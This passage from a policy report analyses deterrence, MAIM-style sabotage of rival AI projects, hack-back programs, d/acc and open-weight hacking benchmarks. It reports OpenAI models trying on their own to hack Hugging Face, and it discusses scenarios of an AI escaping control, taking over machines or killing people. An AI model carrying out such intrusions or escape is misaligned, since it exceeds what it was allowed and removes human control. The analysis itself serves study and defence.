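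A side that attacks expects (1 − *P*)*h*. If it waits, it expects (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. When *h* is 0.5, each side can tolerate up to a 50 percent chance that the other will attack. When *h* is 0.9, so that a successful surprise attack is almost as good as peace, the limit is 10 percent.

Schelling found that fear does not build up gradually between two calculating opponents. If both know that both probabilities are below the limit, neither has a reason to strike first, even after considering the other's fear. If either probability is above the limit, both attack.

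The limit also depends on how much a surprise attack hurts the victim. If the attacker still gains 0.5 but the victim loses 10, the limit falls from 50 percent to just under 5 percent. Weapons that can ruin a country in one blow therefore make small suspicions dangerous, even if the attacker gains no more than before by using them.

Fear can build up when people react nervously instead of calculating, or when they rely on an imperfect warning system. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will require less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely that a false alarm will start a war. Its rival notices the increased danger and does the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but neither could check that the other would wait in an emergency. Schelling suggested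 that the richer side might pay to improve its opponent's warning system.

### From one pair to 190

Among *n* holders there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two holders make one pair, 20 make 190, and 1,000 make 499,500. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the danger need not grow as fast as the number of pairs, but each holder still has more of the others to watch as their number grows.

To extend the nervous case to more holders, suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, and fear adds 5 percent of the chance it sees of each other holder attacking. With two holders, the chance settles at about 0.105 percent each. With 20, it settles at 2 percent each, and the chance that at least one attacks in a given year is about one in three, compared with about 2 percent without fear. With 21, each holder's chance keeps rising and never settles. The 5 percent figure is invented, but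 the example shows that a level of fear that adds little risk between two rivals can be disastrous among many.

The presence of many armed actors also discourages deliberate first strikes. A country that destroys one of its 19 rivals still faces the other 18, all of them now alarmed. This restraint disappears if someone gets a weapon that can disable all their rivals at once.

Attackers are also harder to identify when many countries are armed. When only two countries have a weapon, the victim knows whom to blame, but with 20 there are 19 suspects. If the victim is 80 percent sure who attacked, retaliation has a one-in-five chance of hitting an innocent country, which may then retaliate too. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar, with pointing out that a third party could deliberately start a war between two others with an attack of unclear origin. Two rivals also find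 it harder to relax their alerts together when each has a third party to worry about.

### What nuclear deterrence needs

Nuclear deterrence works if an attacker expects ruinous retaliation. The victim must have weapons left after the first strike and know who launched it, and the attacker's leaders must care whether they and their country survive.

Schelling used gunfights with revolvers in the Old West to explain why weapons must be able to survive a first strike. Each gunfighter could kill the other, so whoever drew first had the advantage. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would have gained by drawing first.

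Larger arsenals can therefore be safer than smaller ones. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left for retaliation, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one of the country's. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. This reasoning supports more weapons per holder but does not show that having more holders is safer.

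Missile submarines make good retaliatory weapons because they are hard to find. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040 navies would have seen a century's worth of progress, and submarines built to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

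Cheap, concealed weapons easily meet the first condition, because an attacker can't destroy every copy of a computer program or every freezer that might hold a vial of germs. But a hidden weapon deters only rivals who know about it, and the other two conditions often fail. Hackers attack through other people's computers, and a germ may spread for days before anyone falls ill. The FBI took seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax letters. Retaliating with a contagious germ would be a poor threat, since the disease could return to the country that released it. And when weapons are cheap enough for individuals, some holders won't care about surviving.

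### The attacker's dilemma

After its bomb narrowly missed Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the Irish Republican Army warned that it had to be lucky only once, while the British government would always have to be lucky. Some security writers describe the opposite situation, the attacker's dilemma, in which an intruder has to avoid every mistake because a defender has to notice only one.

Suppose an attacker gains *G* if nobody identifies them and loses *L* if somebody does, and the chance of being identified is *e*. The expected result is (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, so the attack doesn't pay if *e* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, any chance above 10 percent is enough. An attack can therefore have a negative expected result even when it takes fewer resources than defense, so many independent holders of the technology could live in peace without a central guard, provided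 that enough of them cooperate to find and punish attackers.

Complicated attacks are the easiest to deter. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 5 percent chance of giving the attacker away, the chance of detection is 64 percent. Accomplices add to the risk because any of them might talk. AI could weaken this protection by replacing accomplices and reducing the number of steps. If a tool cuts the same attack to two steps, the chance of detection falls to just under 10 percent, and the attack becomes worthwhile to the attacker again even if the penalty is nine times the gain.

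The formula also assumes that a detected attacker gains nothing. If the police identify a murderer only after the murder, the murderer keeps the gain. The chance of detection then has to exceed *G*/*L* to deter the attack, or about 11 percent in the same example. If the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection would not deter it.

For someone indifferent to punishment, *L* is zero, so they would have a reason to attack unless they were certain to be detected in time to be stopped. The dilemma therefore doesn't restrain the apocalyptic residual. Defenders have to keep such people from getting the weapon or from using it.

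One published objection is that superintelligence could weaken the attacker's dilemma, which depends on victims surviving the first attack, others being able to punish the attacker, and everything happening where rivals can watch. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might move factories underground or into space, expand them rapidly and attack as soon as it had invented a weapon that nobody expected. Detection would then be less likely, and a hidden attacker would have less to lose. How much this would weaken the dilemma is hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

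### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states prevent this situation by stopping one another from building superintelligence first. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even overcoming their nuclear deterrents, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project. If every government understands this, none should expect a bid for AI dominance to succeed. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

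Sabotage would escalate in stages:

1. Spies learn what a rival's AI developers are doing.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those buildings.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

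The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They suggest that even a tenfold speedup could fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) uses offense-dominance to keep the peace. The largest data centers are hard to hide and easy to damage, and building them underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Such vulnerability is normally dangerous, but here it means that nobody can race ahead without risking an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left both sides' cities exposed. They also recommend remote sites, so that a strike wouldn't endanger a city, and inspections that would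 let rivals distinguish a threatening project from an ordinary AI service.

MAIM is designed for a few cautious governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI often favors attack in biology and critical infrastructure, and that threats can't be relied on to deter terrorists or reckless states. They would therefore keep advanced chips and the most dangerous AI capabilities away from both groups. Under this plan, several states would share power and nearly everyone else would be denied it.

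### Would the threat work?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about 25 percent. The estimates are personal judgments, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

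Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a government loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well keep going and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate as well would reveal its intentions to rivals. This is a good argument that the threat could delay a racer, but a weaker one that it would persuade the racer to stop.

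Critics also doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger sabotage. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals, for example, have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. The comparison is imperfect because a breakthrough inside a rival's data center might be harder to notice than the failure of a country's own power grid.

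Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim may not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, since MAIM works by disabling the project rather than by punishing an attack. That is true, but the victim may still want revenge. AI training also fails for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that its unpredictability would help saboteurs hide. A government could therefore blame a rival for an accidental fault. On the other hand, sabotage that nobody notices can't serve as a warning.

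The threat may also get cruder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Better algorithms and distributed training might eventually make huge data centers unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to give governments some years to build a more reliable inspection system. They add that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

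Work published in 2026 has not settled the dispute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes attacks on data centers that train or run military AI as plausible. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Such evidence would make the threat of attack credible, but it would also make the crisis more dangerous. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins and that America will stay ahead, which would be unexpected from a government that had been deterred.

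### Letting companies strike back

American law generally forbids companies to break into the computers of criminals who attacked them. Supporters of "hacking back" want to relax this rule. In terms of the detection formula, their best argument concerns criminals whose own governments won't arrest them. These criminals face almost no penalty even when identified, and wrecking their equipment would impose one.

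In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee proposed letting the president license American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats by issuing letters of marque, which once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The hackers would keep a share of what they seized, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. President James Madison issued more than 500 such letters in the War of 1812. Many privateers also committed piracy, especially in peacetime, when their legal income stopped.

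President Trump chose a more restrictive plan. His memorandum of August 12, 2026 creates a program in which vetted companies may spy on foreign criminal groups or damage their systems on the government's behalf. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), officials must approve each operation, and a company must stop if it strays outside the approved limits. The company must also put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum gave officials until October 11 to write the detailed procedures.

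These companies can't legally attack without permission, so they are not holders in this report's sense. The program therefore expands a central guard more than it distributes security. Lee's privateers could have more freedom, depending on the terms of their letters of marque, and would also have a financial reason to attack on weak evidence.

Supporters of the program argue that the government has too few people. In *Missed the Marque*, Hardy (2026) cites the view that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command concentrate on other threats. Private firms could deal with some of the rest. Hardy accepts that the shortage is real but doubts that the program will attract the best companies, since they would take on considerable risk for no obvious financial reward.

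Part of that risk is legal. The memorandum relies on an exception for law enforcement, and no court has decided whether that exception covers private companies. A company could also face charges in the country whose computers it enters. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* notes that the United States has itself charged foreign hackers more than once.

Bystanders are also at risk, because criminals often work through other people's computers and even a careful investigation can identify the wrong culprit. If 95 percent of identifications were correct, about ten of every 200 operations would still be against the wrong target. Microsoft drew criticism for harming innocent third parties when it disrupted a criminal network called Citadel in 2013, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026).

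The worst mistake would be to hit a foreign government. The memorandum excludes groups that belong to a foreign state or take all their orders from one, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that criminals with some state support are covered unless clear intelligence shows that a government is in charge. A company might therefore attack what it believes is a gang and damage a military unit. The foreign government would probably blame Washington, whose officials had approved the operation.

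## The case for distributing defensive technology and AI

Supporters of distributed security want most protection to protect people without threatening others, so that people have little reason to strike back and little need to trust a guard. For example, a company that repairs its own servers needs no federal license and can't hit a foreign military unit by mistake, and a family that filters the air in its home threatens nobody.

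The best-known program for distributing defensive technology is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in a 2023 essay. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) defines the aim as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities.

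### Why easy defense supports free societies

Buterin's first argument comes from geography. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent and democratic, and they helped the people of Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia, live largely outside the control of any state. The open steppes of Eurasia had few such barriers, and conquerors ruled them. Islands, like mountains, are hard to invade, and they are also easy to trade with.

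These examples are suggestive, but counterexamples are easy to find. Japan is an island country, yet emperors and warlords ruled it for most of its history. Medieval castles made defense easier for the lords who owned them and left everyone else dependent on those lords. Buterin himself says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not feudalism's, so he cares who owns the defenses as well as how good they are.

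His second argument is that better defenses reduce the need for policing. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to punish people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. In the earlier formula, a government can reduce the number of holders by denying people tools, or reduce each holder's chance of attacking by watching them, but reducing the share of attempts that succeed usually takes much less coercion.

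Buterin accepts part of the five-step argument. He thinks that where defense is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. But he also thinks people can change offense-dominance by choosing what to build, so he takes the argument mainly as a reason to start building defenses early.

### What belongs in d/acc

Buterin divides defenses into four kinds:

- Physical defenses include local supplies of food, power and communications. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains and not from the explosions.
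- Biological defenses include clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many places can make.
- Computer defenses include browsers that keep websites away from a user's files, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing which citizens they are.
- Information defenses help when reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes on the social network X, which favors corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

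Most defenses of the first three kinds protect only their owners' bodies, buildings or systems, so they pass the earlier test of being hard to turn into weapons. Information defenses are a less clear case, because a tool that labels falsehoods affects what other people believe, and someone could take control of it.

Buterin illustrates the biological part with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Most people do nothing special, because filters already clean the air around them. Pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask in response, and stay home if they test positive. The disease disappears in two months.

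Suppose each infected person would infect five others without precautions, and filters cut that to two. If 60 percent of people follow the rules and infect nobody, each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the epidemic shrinks. If only 40 percent do, the average is 1.2 and the epidemic grows. The plan could therefore work without police if the filters are good and most people cooperate.

D/acc also needs money. Companies often profit by controlling something customers need, and d/acc is meant to minimize that kind of control. Buterin concedes that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary, and he has spent years designing ways to fund public goods. Until one of those funding methods works at scale, people will probably get less protection than they would collectively be willing to pay for.

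### What Buterin rejects

Some supporters of decentralized technology care little whether it favors defense. Buterin thinks their approach may prevent the dictatorship they fear, but would leave everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to someone who poses as a protector and never gives up that role.

He also rejects defense under central control, because the center is often a source of danger itself. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The pandemic's origin is still disputed, but the delay supports his argument either way, because people who rely on one authority for their facts all share its mistakes.

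He doesn't favor slowing technology in general either, because he thinks growth has done enormous good and that those who cheat on a slowdown would get ahead of those who comply.

Buterin has reservations about simply giving everyone a superintelligence. In 2023 he doubted that many competing superintelligences would stay in balance. The leading version of Ethereum's software fell from a share of over 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to keep any one version from dominating. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for similar efforts to stop it. Even if the balance held, he feared that humans would end up as the AIs' pets, and he preferred AI that extends human abilities to AI that acts alone.

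In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that economies of scale increasingly help the largest companies and governments pull away from everyone else, and he supports policies that spread technology and know-how more widely. He grants that a world with more powerful actors has more people who could cause a catastrophe, and he proposes d/acc, his program for accelerating defensive technology, to make that world safe. The two programs therefore depend on each other, and the risk of catastrophe grows if capabilities spread faster than defenses.

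### If there isn't much time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that d/acc might work over half a century, but that superintelligence could be about six years away. In that case, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and governments also have to slow the dangerous ones.

He largely agrees. His first choice is legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI, but also for the companies that offer or develop it. Unusually, he also proposes holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give the owner of a neglected server a reason to secure it, which the trailing-edge organizations in the chapter on software lack. If liability isn't enough, he would support a way to pause most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two. He describes both measures as stopgaps,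 since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

In July 2025 Buterin replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. He argued that if AI can cure diseases and transform industry within a few years, people should also be able to clean their air, detect new germs and fix most flaws in their software.

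This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it doesn't show that defenders would keep up. They would need AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and in the scenario the AI they rely on turns against them. They would also have to install the defenses. An AI might design a good air filter in an afternoon, but putting one in every school would take much longer. Buterin still favored slowing down, and his reply is stronger as an argument against letting one trusted group race ahead to protect everyone else.

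### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offers a way to think about how much time defenders have. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out massive attacks and that the world isn't ready, but she rejects the usual conclusion that governments must keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely.

Toner's reason is that the most advanced AI costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. The rising cost lets governments watch the few companies able to build the best model. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so in time almost anyone could have AI that can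 do it.

Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs still need enriched uranium, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that this physical bottleneck makes nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, those controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

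Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. In that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might train power company staff, build defensive tools with the best available AI, stockpile masks, or screen DNA orders. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe the same aim more generally as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of spread.

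Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of the most dangerous capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting those capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner therefore supports some restrictions, but only to gain time.

She also acknowledges that the plan could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI that is smarter than people and out of their control, since nobody has experience with that.

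### How long the buffer is for hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of this gap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

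The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. They ranged from problems for technically minded beginners to ones for people with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

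The other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model that stops partway may also have the hacking skill for the next step but be unable to carry out a long plan.

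The four-to-seven-month range describes only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the leaders even when it was new. However, AISI estimated that a full run of the network attack cost only $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus may not need the best model.

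The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it doesn't show how well these models would do against a well-guarded company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly compared the leading American models with Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model whose maker was about to release its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

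| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score for turning known browser flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the source of the 76 percent score, also suggests a reason for the difference. An American official accused Kimi K3's maker of training it on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would have contained little about it. If this is right, safeguards on closed models lengthen the buffer by keeping such material out of the outputs that imitators train on.

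But a company can get around this by teaching the skill directly. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, by having it practice finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August the model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it trailed both at building attacks. Z.ai let selected security partners test it for two weeks before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

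If GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, as some people think, the buffer for that level of skill was about five months. That is long enough for a browser maker to find and fix hundreds of flaws, but not for most organizations to replace old equipment. Weeks after a free PHP fix was released, many users still hadn't installed it.

Suppose half of the organizations that are still vulnerable adapt every six months. With the older lag of six to ten months, 31 to 50 percent would still be exposed when the capability spread. With the shorter lag of four to seven months, 45 to 63 percent would still be exposed. If organizations adapted twice as fast, that would fall to 20 to 40 percent. Faster adaptation could more than make up for the shorter lag, but someone would have to make it happen.

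### The dispute over open-weight models

Because the lag is short, some people see little point in restricting AI that can hack. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from criminals. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases and export controls could give a few companies and agencies more power while doing little about weak computer systems.

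In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restrictions do more harm than good. He points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Attackers would rather avoid closed models, whose owners watch for misuse, and can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Saxe concludes that restricting closed models mostly takes good tools away from defenders. He wants companies to offer closed models widely, monitor their use, and respond quickly to abuse.

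In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use open-weight models to secretly find unknown flaws and to run long, convincing scams. But he thinks defenders should focus on basics such as removing old software, requiring two-factor authentication and dividing up networks.

The case for wide access to monitored closed models is strong, though some attackers use them. The suspect in the Korean bank attacks reportedly used Claude. Other parts of Saxe's argument are weaker. He says defenders are already losing, which gives them a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, but many businesses have a motive to install free updates and still don't. He also says skilled attackers can already get into any organization they like. If so, AI adds little to their abilities, but it could greatly help unskilled attackers, who are far more numerous.

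Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He fears that most AI in democracies will otherwise run on Chinese models, which would then execute commands on important servers. He thinks this danger is much greater than the danger of American releases helping attackers, but he does not estimate either. Someone could agree with him about closed models and still oppose releasing stronger open-weight ones.

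Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has partly changed his mind. In April, his *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* criticized the alarm about open-weight models but granted that the danger to computer systems was more concrete than the dangers people had feared from GPT-4. In the early fall, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He cited GLM-5.3, which had reached the same level, and noted that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release.

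PHP2Shell and a series of other serious flaws followed, in a period that some people call Black October. Lambert (2026) wrote on October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he isn't a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He still thought some warnings had been exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

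Lambert cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He is somewhat reassured that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. But criminals have been luring people to websites for decades, so that is probably easier than building the site.

A bigger problem with the comparison to April is that when GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla and other defenders had already had almost five months to use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as defenders. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release may therefore show that this buffer worked, not that it was unnecessary.

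October doesn't prove the opposite either, since there is no public evidence that open-weight models were responsible for the attacks on PHP.

The best example in favor of open-weight models is Hugging Face's use of one to defend itself against closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which a critic quoted in the article calls overstated. One success can't establish Delangue's claim, but the incident does support Buterin's warning about the center. If Hugging Face had depended entirely on OpenAI for its defense, it would have been relying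 on the company whose models were attacking it.

### What distributed defense may not stop

The main objection to d/acc, raised at the start, is that a single undefendable weapon would be enough to defeat it. If there are 20 dangerous technologies, and for each there is an independent 95 percent chance that a good defense will be ready in time, the chance of being ready for all 20 is only 36 percent. Some defenses, such as clean air, reduce the problem by covering many threats at once, but people may invent weapons that no existing defense covers.

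Supporters can reply that central control faces similar odds, because a guard has to keep every one of the 20 from leaking. They can also combine distributed defenses with narrow restrictions, since d/acc doesn't require anyone to publish instructions for making mirror bacteria.

Another objection is that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. AISI notes that releasing a model's weights permanently removes these options. A company that waits can still release the model later, so when the danger is uncertain, it makes sense to wait at least until defenders have tested it. Z.ai's two weeks were a small step towards this, but only the quickest defenders could repair much in that time.

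Waiting can also do harm. Defenders who can't get the closed model have to work without it, and a company or government that gains enough power in the meantime may never give it up. Toner proposes delaying releases for a limited time and using that time well, which seems better than treating either releasing or waiting as harmless.

Barten and Martin argued in 2025 that defenders have to obey rules that attackers ignore. Laws against hacking back and required vaccine trials are two examples.

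Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry in 2022 about AI that escapes human control. He doubted that people with obedient AI could protect the world from it. The escaped AI would be free to steal, deceive and kill, while its opponents would have to follow laws, persuade governments and decide how far to trust their own systems.

This objection matters most for defenses that require power over other people. Nobody needs permission to wear a mask, filter the air at home or update their own computer. Defenders who obey the law can also hire openly, share what they learn and buy all the computing power they can afford. But they can't find and stop an escaped AI running on thousands of other people's machines just by protecting their own. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable would leave fewer machines open to capture, but it wouldn't stop an AI that had already taken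 over enough of them.

### Giving people defenses and giving them AI

Many arguments for distributing defenses don't support distributing general-purpose AI, although people often argue for the two together. The five-step argument applies differently to each.

| What people receive | Can they use it to attack others? | Can anyone withdraw or correct it? | How the five-step argument applies |
|---|---|---|---|
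| Masks and air filters | No | There is rarely a need | It fails at step 2 |
| Software updates that install themselves | Hardly, once nearly everyone has them | Yes, with another update | It mostly fails at step 2 |
| A closed AI model that finds flaws, with monitoring | Yes, until the company notices | Yes | Monitoring weakens step 4, but users depend on the company |
| An open-weight model with the same skill | Yes | No | It applies wherever attack is cheaper than defense |

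A general model may help defenders more in one field and attackers more in another, and the benefit in one doesn't make up for the harm in the other. For example, an open-weight model might make software much safer but also make it much easier to create a dangerous germ, and safer software wouldn't stop an epidemic. The case for releasing a model therefore has to hold in every field where it could help someone cause a catastrophe, unless its makers remove the dangerous knowledge in a way that users can't reverse. AISI's results cover only hacking, so they can't settle whether the case holds in other fields.

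This doesn't rule out open-weight models in general. Most are far too weak to help cause a catastrophe, and even a strong one may add little risk once similar models are available, because it gives dangerous capabilities to far fewer new people than the first release did.

People can also benefit from an AI's work without access to the AI. Hundreds of millions of Firefox users could install the fixes that Mozilla made with Mythos Preview, and none of them needed access to the model. This is close to ideal for defenders who worry about misuse, but Buterin would see it as only half a solution, because Anthropic decided who could use the model. A volunteer who maintains a less famous program may need it as much as Mozilla did and have no way to get it.

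## Central control and its own dangers

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview because nobody else had it. Some writers want to go much further with the most destructive technologies and have one authority, or very few, hold them and stop everyone else from getting them.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom sees two general remedies if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. One is preventive policing that catches nearly anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment would deter. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. Some dangers call for both. A government that watches its own citizens perfectly can still start a war, and even without war, one country could endanger the world by letting people make deadly pathogens in private. Bostrom compares such a country to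 a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country avoids surveillance out of respect for privacy.

Bostrom describes a possible system of policing in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He estimates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output, and the savings from reduced crime might well exceed the cost.

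Lost liberty would be harder to recover. Bostrom expects that after attacks had ruined a few major cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million worldwide were plotting, about 800,000 innocent people would be jailed.

Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear danger before they started building the system. It would take years to build, but they might have only hours or days if a blogger worked out how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might later switch it fully on. He does not say whether the remedies are worth their dangers.

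### A monopoly for two governments

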